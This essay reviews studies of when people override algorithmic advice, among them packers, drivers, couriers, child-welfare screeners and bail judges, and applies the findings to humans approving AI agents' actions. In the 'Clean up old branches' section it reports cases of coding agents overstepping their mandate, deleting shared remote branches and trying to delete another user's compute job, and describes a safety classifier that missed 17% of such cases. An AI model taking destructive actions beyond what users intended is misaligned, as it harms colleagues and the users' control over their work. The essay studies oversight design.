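*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers in warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Software assigned items to boxes and set the packing order to minimize empty space. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't carry out the instructions exactly or doesn't want to. Fitting everything into a small box can be hard, so a packer who wants to finish without a struggle may choose a larger one, even though the software is designed to fill the box.

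According to slides about the study by Imdahl, about three quarters of the switches were to larger boxes, and packing took 50% longer when packers switched. Packers probably switched most often on awkward orders, which would have taken longer than average in any box, so the extra time doesn't show that switching was a mistake.

Sun and colleagues' field experiment is better evidence. They trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the packages the model had picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), an article from Zhang's university, reports that the change could save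 Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

The model could predict these switches using only data the company already had, which suggests that many of them were reactions to awkward instructions rather than to facts only the packer could see. This isn't conclusive, because the model might also have learned that the recorded sizes of some products were often wrong. But when a system's designers can predict an override, they may be able to prevent it by recommending something people are willing to do.

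Other workers also seem to prefer easier tasks. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025), which found that couriers favour nearby stops, describes research on radiologists who received their tasks in a set order but did quick ones first and grouped similar ones together. This made the workload easier to handle but lowered their productivity. In another study the paper describes, managers followed recommended price cuts more closely when they thought stock was scarce, which suggests their target differed from the algorithm's.

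A packer can save effort by overriding a recommendation, but someone approving an AI agent's action usually saves effort by accepting it. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues also saved effort by accepting them.

There are exceptions, because the result may affect the approver later. A developer might refuse a working 2,000-line change because someone will have to maintain it. Such refusals are more likely when the agent presents a plan, which may be one reason Claude Code users reject plans more often than single actions.

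### Seeing the context

Drivers get much of the information that route guidance lacks by watching the road. They have to do this anyway, so noticing a closed lane or an empty main road takes no extra effort. A person approving AI outputs usually sees only what the system displays, and has to stop and look for anything else.

Whether a request is worth checking depends on how much damage it could do. Suppose it takes one minute to check which files a command would delete, and three hours (180 minutes) to repair a bad deletion. If the check always reveals a bad deletion, it saves time on average when more than one such command in 180 is bad. If the worst outcome would take only five minutes to repair, the check saves time only when more than one command in five is bad. An approver who checks some requests and approves others without checking may be using their time sensibly. But they need to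 know how much damage a command could do before deciding whether to check it, and the prompt may not show this.

An approver may also have too little time to use the information shown. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had the students' answers, the points the AI had given and a sample solution, but only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

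The participants had expertise, but the materials gave them little information about the particular students that the AI lacked. A lecturer who had taught the course might have remembered telling the class that an unusual method was acceptable, while someone with only the sample solution would probably take points off for it, as the AI might. Faas and colleagues cite a theory that oversight works only if the person has enough knowledge to recognise a problem, the power to intervene, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly.

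*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes two experiments in which people received extra information about the situation they were deciding on. The information made people agree with the AI more when its suggestions were always right. When the AI was sometimes wrong, the information helped people work out where it went wrong and made them less likely to follow bad suggestions.

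That result is better than the one in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, where a fuller display made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed. But the used-car display added more of the AI's own conclusions, while information about the situation gave people something to check the AI against.

### "Clean up old branches"

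Developers often have private information when they approve an agent's action, because they know what they meant by their instructions. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its log of incidents with its own agents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Developers keep local branches on their own computers and remote branches on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

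This example combines private information with a difference in goals. A navigation app's task is to find the fastest route, so its recommendation can be right even if the driver doesn't want it, whereas a coding agent's task is to do what the user asked, so it has made an error if it misunderstands the user's goal. The user's intention is the private information that would correct that error.

Anthropic's automated check shows how hard it is to infer that intention from a conversation. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and blocks actions that it classifies as dangerous and unauthorised. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed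 set of changes) hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. The user is better placed to judge than any outside reviewer because they already know what they meant.

But the user still has to notice that the command goes further than they intended. If the prompt shows `git push origin --delete` followed by a pattern or a long list of names, an experienced developer may recognise that this deletes branches from the server. Someone else may see the word "delete", remember asking for old branches to be removed, and click "allow". Because the command looks like a reasonable response to the request, remembering the request could even make the user less suspicious.

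The prompt "This will delete 14 branches from the shared server, including one that Maria changed yesterday" would be much more likely to remind users what they intended and give them a reason to compare it with the action. A locked gate gives a driver the same reminder.

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared group of computers and tried to delete it. The user presumably knew which job was theirs, but if the prompt showed only a number, they might not realise that the job belonged to someone else. A more useful reminder here would be the job's owner and start time, which would be easier to recognise.

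Clear wording isn't enough if the approver lacks the context. A company might ask a security specialist to approve the deletion of those 14 branches. The specialist could understand the command perfectly and see its dangers better than the user, but not know which branches the user had in mind or whether Maria still needed hers. Private information should lead approvers to reject the right requests only when they have it or can easily get it, and the request makes them think of it.

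No known study of approval prompts has separately varied whether people have information the system lacks and whether they have preferences it does not account for. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is of limited help, because the testers were working outside their own projects and had little private information about what the command would do.

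## Do people override when advice conflicts with their experience?

People often override advice that conflicts with their experience, but the conflict doesn't always mean the advice is wrong. Advice can conflict with what they see now, how the system performed before, or what they already believe.

| The advice conflicts with | Driver | Approver | When the conflict is evidence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
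| What the person sees now | The app reports a jam where cars are moving freely | An agent reports that it has fixed a bug, but the test still fails | Usually, if the person can see the part that matters |
| How the system performed before | The app's last shortcut ended in a traffic jam | The agent deleted the wrong file last week | Weakly, unless the present case resembles the earlier one |
| What the person already believes | The driver is sure that the main road is always faster | A manager thinks that a recommended applicant doesn't seem like a salesperson | Only if the belief is accurate |

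A person's current observations are usually the best evidence because they concern the particular recommendation, but they can still mislead. A driver may see an empty main road when there is a jam around the next bend. Similarly, a reviewer may see a test fail because the test is out of date rather than because of a fault in the agent's code.

A past error is mainly evidence of how often the system errs. If 18 of an app's last 20 shortcuts were good, a driver can expect about 90% of future ones to be good. One more bad shortcut lowers this to about 86% (18 of 21), which is rarely a reason to stop using the app. But if the bad shortcuts all used the same road, the driver has good reason to avoid that road, as the data scientist in the Philippines did.

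Beliefs are the hardest to assess because an accurate belief and a prejudice can feel the same to the person who holds them. A commuter's view of the main road may come from hundreds of trips or from one bad morning years ago.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) open *Algorithm Aversion* with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. They suggest that most people would shrug off their own mistake but lose confidence in a GPS that made the same one. The driver is only an illustration, and their five studies were about forecasts.

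In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Each participant saw how the model's predictions for 15 students turned out, how their own turned out, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10, with one choice covering all of the next ten students.

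People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. The same happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, where their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

Across the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, people who had seen it do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. The difference was not significant in the fourth.

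The effect was not always large. In the biggest study by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model would make a larger number of perfect predictions than they would. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen its results, compared with 55% if they had.

Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. People in that study who had seen no results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right. Those who had seen its results still expected about 15. Their mistake was to prefer a human forecaster, since people ranked only about two states exactly right. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, while people who saw only their own results did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

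These participants had to commit to one forecaster before seeing its next predictions, which drivers and approvers rarely have to do. A driver can follow an app to one junction and ignore it at the next. Dietvorst's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three later studies in which people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. Someone who has seen a coding agent make mistakes may therefore keep using it because they can refuse individual actions.

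### Do people still judge algorithms more harshly?

People may prefer their own judgement to any advice. Tse et al. (2024) attribute this explanation to Logg and colleagues, who found that people sometimes favour algorithms over human advisers. It can't account for all of Dietvorst and colleagues' original results, because they found the same effect when the alternative was a stranger's forecast. But people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecast than over their own, so attachment to their own forecasts probably contributed.

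In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) removed that attachment by giving practitioners two ready-made forecasts to use in making their own. One came from a person and the other from either another person or an algorithm. Participants showed very little aversion to algorithms, but they were less likely to notice that a source had a better record when it was an algorithm. An AI system may therefore need an especially good record before the people who approve its outputs give it credit.

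How harshly people judge algorithms may also depend on what they consider normal. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), participants read about a college test in which an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate, and rated how serious and worrying the mistake was from 1 to 6. When participants had read that officers usually made these decisions, the algorithm's mistake scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When they had read that algorithms usually did, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, though the college was fictional and participants had nothing at stake. If the same applies to real decisions, drivers who grew up with navigation apps should be more forgiving of them than earlier drivers were.

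Other recent experiments found no special penalty for AI. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour human answers. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people saw identical records of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. A better record raised expectations most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice. Participants later learned whether they had done well or badly at predicting the next outcome, and chose between AI and human predictions for a final round. Those told they had done badly did not turn away from AI significantly more than from humans.

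People rely less on an AI tool after seeing it make more errors, but the drop can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents for each correct diagram.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average value of a chance at the observed success rate | Average bid |
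|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The middle column gives the value of a chance, which is the reward multiplied by the tool's success rate in the demonstration. This value fell by 20 cents from the best record to the worst, but bids fell by only six cents. People undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one, so they were cautious but not very responsive to the tool's record. This may have been partly reasonable, since ten attempts are limited evidence and participants may have doubted their ability to write good instructions for the tool, as they were required to do.

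Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because those errors are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not significant.

### Judging a system by how often it agrees

Prior beliefs matter most when people have no record of the system's successes and failures. Drivers who know an area may reject a correct recommendation because it differs from the route they think is best. Schaub, Hipp and colleagues call this an incredulity error in *On Credibility Improvements for Automotive Navigation Systems* (2012). They argue that navigation systems often give drivers too little information to check why a route is better.

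*To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that few studies have examined how people rely on AI when they get little feedback on its performance. It gives the example of *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* by Lu and Yin (2021), which describes three experiments. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

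In the first experiment, 301 people each made 20 predictions about dates for which most people feel sure of the answer. Lu and Yin designed three models that agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates. All three were right 70% of the time. To keep accuracy equal, they made each model contradict as many wrong majority answers as correct ones. Participants never learned which answers were right.

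Participants then made ten harder predictions, for which all three models gave the same answers. When their first answer differed from the model's, those who had used the most agreeable model switched to its answer more often than those who had used the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. People also rated the agreeable model as more accurate and competent, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

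In a second experiment, 466 people made 20 predictions and then learned that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. After that, people with the more accurate model relied on it more, and how often they had agreed with their model earlier no longer had a significant effect. Among people whose model was right 80% of the time, those who had agreed with it more seemed to rely on it slightly less, though this difference could easily be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that when an accurate model has often contradicted people, they may start to doubt their own ability.

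The third experiment tested whether people's reliance on the model depends on how sure they are when they agree or disagree with it. Neither of the two predicted effects held in general. Being contradicted on questions they felt sure about made people rely on the model less, but only if the model had also agreed with them on other questions they felt sure about. This finding is less secure because the groups ended up with different levels of agreement, and Lu and Yin had to limit the analysis to 308 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

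Agreement can be a sensible test if the person knows the subject. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability h, the system is right with probability s, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

hs + (1 − h)(1 − s) = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)s.

An expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with a system that is right 80% of the time in 74% of cases, and with one that is right 60% of the time in 58%. The expert can therefore identify the better system by how often they agree with it. Someone who is right half the time will agree with every system in half of cases, so they can't use agreement to tell which system is better. If a person is usually wrong about some kind of question, the better system will agree with them less often than the worse one.

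People can also disagree with a system for reasons other than its answer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud as they made predictions with an AI. The researchers identified intuitions about the right answer, about which facts should matter, and about what the AI was likely to get wrong. A loan officer might object that an applicant seems reliable, that a postcode should not count, or that the system probably has no data on businesses like this one. Intuitions about the AI's limits are especially useful against plausible errors because they can lead people to reject an answer they would otherwise have believed.

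Explanations did not always help people use these intuitions well. When the AI showed which facts had influenced a prediction, people relied on the AI too much and their decisions did not improve. They did better when it showed similar past cases, outperforming both the AI alone and people alone. This is possibly because past cases give people something to compare with the AI's answer, while a list of influential facts can make a wrong answer seem well reasoned.

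### When the belief is a stereotype

A stereotype can make biased advice seem correct. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem was not specific to AI.

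This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants.

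Professionals may also fail to notice discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) studied 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

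When an AI recommends one qualified applicant over another, the approver may have no reason to suspect discrimination, because a pattern may appear only after hundreds of decisions. Approvers who share the AI's bias have even less reason to object, since each recommendation confirms what they already believe.

### Who finds out about mistakes?

Experience can correct a false belief only if people learn how their decisions turned out. Drivers usually find out sooner than people who approve AI outputs, but neither group normally sees what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

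| Decision | What a driver learns | What an approver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | The trip goes about as predicted | Nothing seems to go wrong |
| Accepts wrong advice | The road is jammed or blocked | The action fails at once, or causes harm that appears later or never |
| Overrides advice | How long their own route took, but not the recommended one | How the work went without the output, but not what the output would have done |

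Overriding gives little feedback, so unjustified distrust can last. A driver who avoids a road after several traffic jams won't notice if new traffic lights have since fixed the problem. But the driver can try the road again on a quiet day and compare the times. An approver can seldom repeat a decision so easily. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never sees how that student would have done there.

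Unjustified trust can also last, but mainly among people who approve AI outputs. In the Seattle simulator, drivers' trust fell after a wrong report because they saw the error on the next stretch of road, but someone who approves an output with a subtle mistake may see no sign of it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of the effect of feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment gave no such feedback.

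| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | Persuaded people 67% of the time | Persuaded people 21% of the time |
| Without feedback | Persuaded people 38% of the time | Persuaded people 48% of the time |

People learned which assistants to trust when they received feedback, but without it, an assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. In another of the four experiments, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% compared with 65%), which also counts against a general aversion to algorithms.

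The questions were unusually hard. Ninety other students who answered them in advance were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, but reported average confidence of 64.3%. By the formula above, people who know so little can't identify a good assistant by how often it agrees with them. Experts working on questions within their expertise should do better without feedback than these students did.

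Other people in an organisation may have the feedback that an approver lacks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can stop a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people can look for problems across many outputs over days or weeks. For example, a bank's analysts might discover that its AI treats women unfairly, but the staff who approve loans can learn from this only if the analysts tell them.

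### Plausible errors and surprising answers

Without feedback, an approver may fall back on accepting outputs that match their own view and rejecting those that don't. They would then approve plausible errors and reject correct but surprising answers. For example, if a developer believes a bug is in the payment code, an agent that makes a neat but useless change there may win approval more easily than one that correctly traces the bug to the calendar.

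The rule does more harm as systems improve. For example, an approver working alone might answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy, making errors that are independent of the system's.

| Outcome | System right 70% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer | 490 | 665 |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 90 | 15 |
| Rejects a correct answer | 210 | 285 |
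| Rejects a wrong answer | 210 | 35 |

With the weaker system, half of the 420 rejections are mistakes. With the better one, 285 of the 320 rejections (89%) are mistakes. The approver gets 700 outcomes right with either system, because someone who accepts only answers they agree with always ends up with their own answer. The company therefore gains nothing from buying the much better system. An approver who tends to make the same mistakes as the system would catch fewer wrong answers than the table shows.

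Disagreement is still a good reason to check an answer. With the better system, 35 of the 320 answers that surprise the approver are wrong (11%), compared with 15 of the 680 that don't (2%). An approver who has time to investigate only some answers should start with the surprising ones but expect most of them to be correct.

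## Are the overrides right?

Some overrides correct real mistakes, but many make the result worse, even when the person had a sensible reason and believes the override helped. People do best when they use relevant information that the system lacked, and worse when they choose whatever is closest or easiest, though few studies separate the different reasons for overriding.

### What a fair test needs

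A person's reason for an override explains the choice but doesn't show that the override helped. The data scientist in the Philippines had a good reason to stay on the main road, but he may still have lost time. Another driver might avoid a road out of superstition and happen to miss an accident there.

To find out whether an override helped, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had accepted the recommendation:

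benefit of overriding = cost of accepting − cost of overriding.

An override should be judged by the person's own goal. Suppose a recommended toll road takes 40 minutes and costs £6, while a free road takes 48 minutes. Refusing the toll road is a mistake if only travel time matters to the driver. But a driver who would pay £30 to save an hour values the extra eight minutes at £4, so taking the free road leaves that driver £2 better off. A driver who would pay £60 to save an hour values them at £8 and ends up £2 worse off. When someone approves an AI's output on behalf of a company or a patient, the judgment should also take into account any harm to that company or patient.

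Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so researchers have to estimate the other.

| How researchers estimate the missing outcome | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system's own forecast | Recorded car trips | The forecast may be wrong |
| Calculate the best choice afterwards | Couriers in Shanghai | The calculation may leave out things the person knew or wanted |
| Study cases where the system made a known error | Child-welfare screeners | The error may affect some kinds of case more than others |
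| Infer it from comparable cases | Bail judges | The cases may differ in ways nobody recorded |

A developer's refusals would be easier to check. A software team could run each refused command on a disposable copy of the project and see what it would have done. This would work for many deletions and code changes, but not for an email to a customer. No known study has done this with refusals from real work.

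Even when the outcomes of both choices are known, a single override shows little about whether a person's habit of overriding is good. Suppose each refusal of an AI output takes a developer two minutes, and two refusals in 100 prevent a three-hour repair. The developer spends 200 minutes to save 360, although 98 of the refusals were unnecessary. A fair test therefore has to add up the losses and savings over many overrides.

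### Did the recorded drivers lose time?

Samson and Sumi compared each trip's duration with the estimated time for the recommended route. The 53 trips with at least one deviation took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than estimated.

| Trips | Number of trips | Average extra time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deviation | 25 | 0.13 minutes | 8.72 minutes |
| One to four deviations | 45 | 1.07 minutes | 10.24 minutes |
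| More deviations | 8 | 14.63 minutes | 17.21 minutes |
| All trips with deviations | 53 | 3.11 minutes | 12.35 minutes |

Eight trips account for about 70% of the total extra time (117 of 165 minutes). The 25 trips with a single deviation took almost exactly the estimated time on average. Across all 53 trips, the standard deviation was 12.35 minutes, which gives a margin of error of about 3.4 minutes either way, so the true average extra time could be zero. The margin should probably be wider, because several trips came from the same driver.

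Deviating didn't necessarily cause the extra time. A traffic jam may both delay a driver and prompt them to look for another route, and a driver who finds the car park full has to go elsewhere whatever the app recommends. Some deviations were missed turns, which add time but aren't overrides.

The 12 trips without deviations could have served as a comparison, but Samson and Sumi left them out of this analysis. If those drivers also arrived three minutes later than the app predicted, the app's estimates were too short and deviating added no time on average. If they arrived on time, deviating more likely added time, although the 12 trips may have been easier in other ways.

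None of the drivers thought that deviating had made their trip longer. Some may not have noticed losing a minute or two, or may not have minded a delay that let them avoid a toll or a dark lane. But the eight trips with the most deviations took an average of almost 15 extra minutes, which is harder to overlook, and these drivers may have blamed the traffic.

### Why 84% of drivers can say that it paid off

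British drivers are even more positive about ignoring their navigation systems. In the RAC's 2026 survey, 89% of sat-nav users said they sometimes ignored the directions, and 84% of those who did said it had turned out well, according to TaxiPoint.

Deviations could still lose time on average, because the 84% is a share of drivers, not of deviations. If only 30% of deviations save time, each independently of the others, a driver who has deviated five times has an 83% chance of having saved time at least once (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83). If people say that ignoring the sat-nav works because they remember a success, a survey could find about 84% even though most deviations lose time. TaxiPoint doesn't report whether ignoring it had to work every time, usually or just once for a driver to be counted.

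Drivers can also misjudge a single trip, because someone who turns out of a queue may never learn that it cleared two minutes later.

But some of these drivers were surely right. Bodyshop Magazine's *Sat-navs raise risk of head-on collision for 10% of drivers* reports that 11% of those surveyed had been sent the wrong way down a one-way street, and 19% down dead ends that were difficult to reverse out of. Refusing to enter a one-way street from the wrong end is right, however long the alternative route takes. The survey's other common complaints were unreported traffic jams (52%) and narrow roads (44%). In those cases, the right choice depends on the size of the jam and how much the driver minds a narrow road.

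The two results also come from different groups of people. The recorded drivers were mostly young Filipinos, and the trips were only a small part of their driving. Neither study can show how often deviating saves time for drivers in general.

### Couriers who go to the nearest stop

A much larger study suggests that people can lose time by choosing what looks closest. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul used records of 1.4 million deliveries made in Shanghai over six months by couriers for Cainiao, a Chinese logistics company. For each route, they solved the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the order of stops with the shortest total travel time. They left out routes with 20 or more stops because the exact answer took too long to compute.

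The researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, or what order those tools recommended. The paper calls the calculated order a recommendation, but a courier who followed the company's app would count as deviating wherever the app chose a different order. The study therefore compares couriers with a calculated optimum and doesn't measure how they responded to advice.

To calculate the optimum, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul trained a model on the couriers' past speeds to predict the time between any two stops at a given hour. The couriers' next stop matched the calculated one in 47% of cases. The share was 65% when only two packages remained, where guessing would give 50%, and fell below 30% when 14 or more remained.

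Distance had the strongest influence on where couriers went next, well ahead of travel time. If the calculated stop was more than about 37% further away than another stop, in both distance and time, couriers were more likely to choose the other one. They favoured nearby stops even more strongly during the evening rush hour and when many packages remained.

The routes couriers chose were predicted to take an average of 91% longer than the optimum. A few extreme routes raise that average, and the median was 54%. Only 6.2% of the chosen routes were predicted to take no longer than the optimum.

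Experience helped mainly with the worst routes. The median excess was 54% for couriers with more than 11 days of previous work and 55% for those with less. But the worst 1% of routes took at least 4.4 times the optimum for the more experienced group and at least 8.6 times for newer couriers.

These losses are probably overstated, partly because the model predicted route times poorly. The couriers' routes took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted for those same routes. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that the couriers did not have better information about traffic than the model, but the gap also shows that the model's predictions were unreliable.

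Choosing the lowest of many uncertain predictions makes the problem worse. Suppose two orders of stops would each take 60 minutes, but the model predicts 50 for one and 70 for the other. The calculation picks the 50-minute order, so a courier who chose the other seems to have picked a route that takes 40% longer, even though both take the same time.

The model also had no information about packages or customers. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul mention that couriers may avoid streets near schools in the morning, or visit an office when someone is there to accept the parcel. A courier who takes a longer route to avoid a second delivery attempt could be saving the company money.

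Still, a preference for near stops would explain much of the pattern, and it resembles the most common complaint among Samson and Sumi's drivers, that a route was "farther" or counter-intuitive. A distant first stop can look like a detour but shorten the whole route, because the courier doesn't have to come back later. Someone approving an agent's actions one at a time could make the same mistake. If an agent proposes writing a test before fixing a bug, the test may look unnecessary when it is the quickest way to get a reliable fix.

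### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County provides better evidence on people who review an AI system's output, because its screening tool showed some wrong scores for a time. Database queries sometimes returned zeros where a family had a record, so the tool calculated the risk from incomplete information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

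Screeners seemed to make up for many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they recommended investigating almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The extra investigations appear to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

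Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. They overrode 43% of the wrong flags and investigated the other 57%. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, and therefore at least 66% of those flagged correctly. Since they investigated correctly flagged cases more often, they had some ability to tell wrong flags from correct ones, but not much.

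In a follow-up with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) accounted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Only 41 cases had wrong flags. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these cases than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, though neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Both papers' findings can be true, because screeners may have rejected wrong flags more often than correct ones and still followed some that they would have done better to ignore.

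The follow-up also found that, among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the tool had displayed a score that was too low. The glitch probably tended to affect families whose risk was higher than even the correct score indicated, since a low score would hardly encourage screeners to investigate. Among investigated cases, those with scores that were too low also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or reopening an earlier case. Screeners were therefore responding to real differences between cases, but we can't tell how well they would have handled errors that occurred at random.

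Screeners also didn't need to notice that a score was wrong. A screener who heard a worrying call and read the family's file could decide to investigate and give the score little weight. Throughout the glitch, screeners had the caller's account and the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. An approver who sees only the AI's summary has none of these advantages.

In these studies, a wrong score is one that the tool miscalculated, not a wrong prediction about a child. Whether a family receives services is also an imperfect outcome measure, because another official makes that decision. Nobody investigates the cases that screeners close, so the data on services also wouldn't show if some of those families needed help.

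Whether screeners' decisions were better than the tool's also depends on the goal. After the tool arrived, screeners recommended investigating 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that these figures would have been 66% and 51% if the county had simply investigated the cases with the highest scores. Screeners' decisions therefore produced a gap of nine percentage points instead of 15. This is an improvement if the county wants a smaller gap, but it doesn't show that screeners made more accurate decisions about individual children.

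### Better with the tool, but are the overrides better?

Newer experiments show that risk scores can help child-welfare workers. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether workers had access to an algorithm in 4,681 cases. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%.

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo tested a risk score with supervisors who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

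Both trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't. They show that the scores contain useful information, but not whether workers were right when they overrode the scores. Testing that would require a third group of cases, in which staff always followed the tool, and few agencies would allow this when a child may be in danger.

Workers may not see some disagreements as overrides. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, mid-range scores may have had little influence on them, which might help explain why they coped well with misleading scores of 11 to 15 but were less successful at rejecting wrong flags.

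### Most judges do worse when they override

Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison between people's overrides and the advice they rejected. In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will commit misconduct, such as missing a court date. The judge can follow its recommendation or override it.

Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because researchers can see what released defendants do, but not what detained defendants would have done. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, researchers can never show from that case that the judge was wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to estimate the missing outcomes and applied them to decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards.

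"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

An example shows why random overrides do harm. Suppose 10% of the defendants the algorithm would release would commit misconduct if released, as would 40% of those it would detain. If a judge picks ten people at random from each group and swaps them, the swap will on average prevent one case of misconduct and allow four. That adds three cases without changing the number of people in jail.

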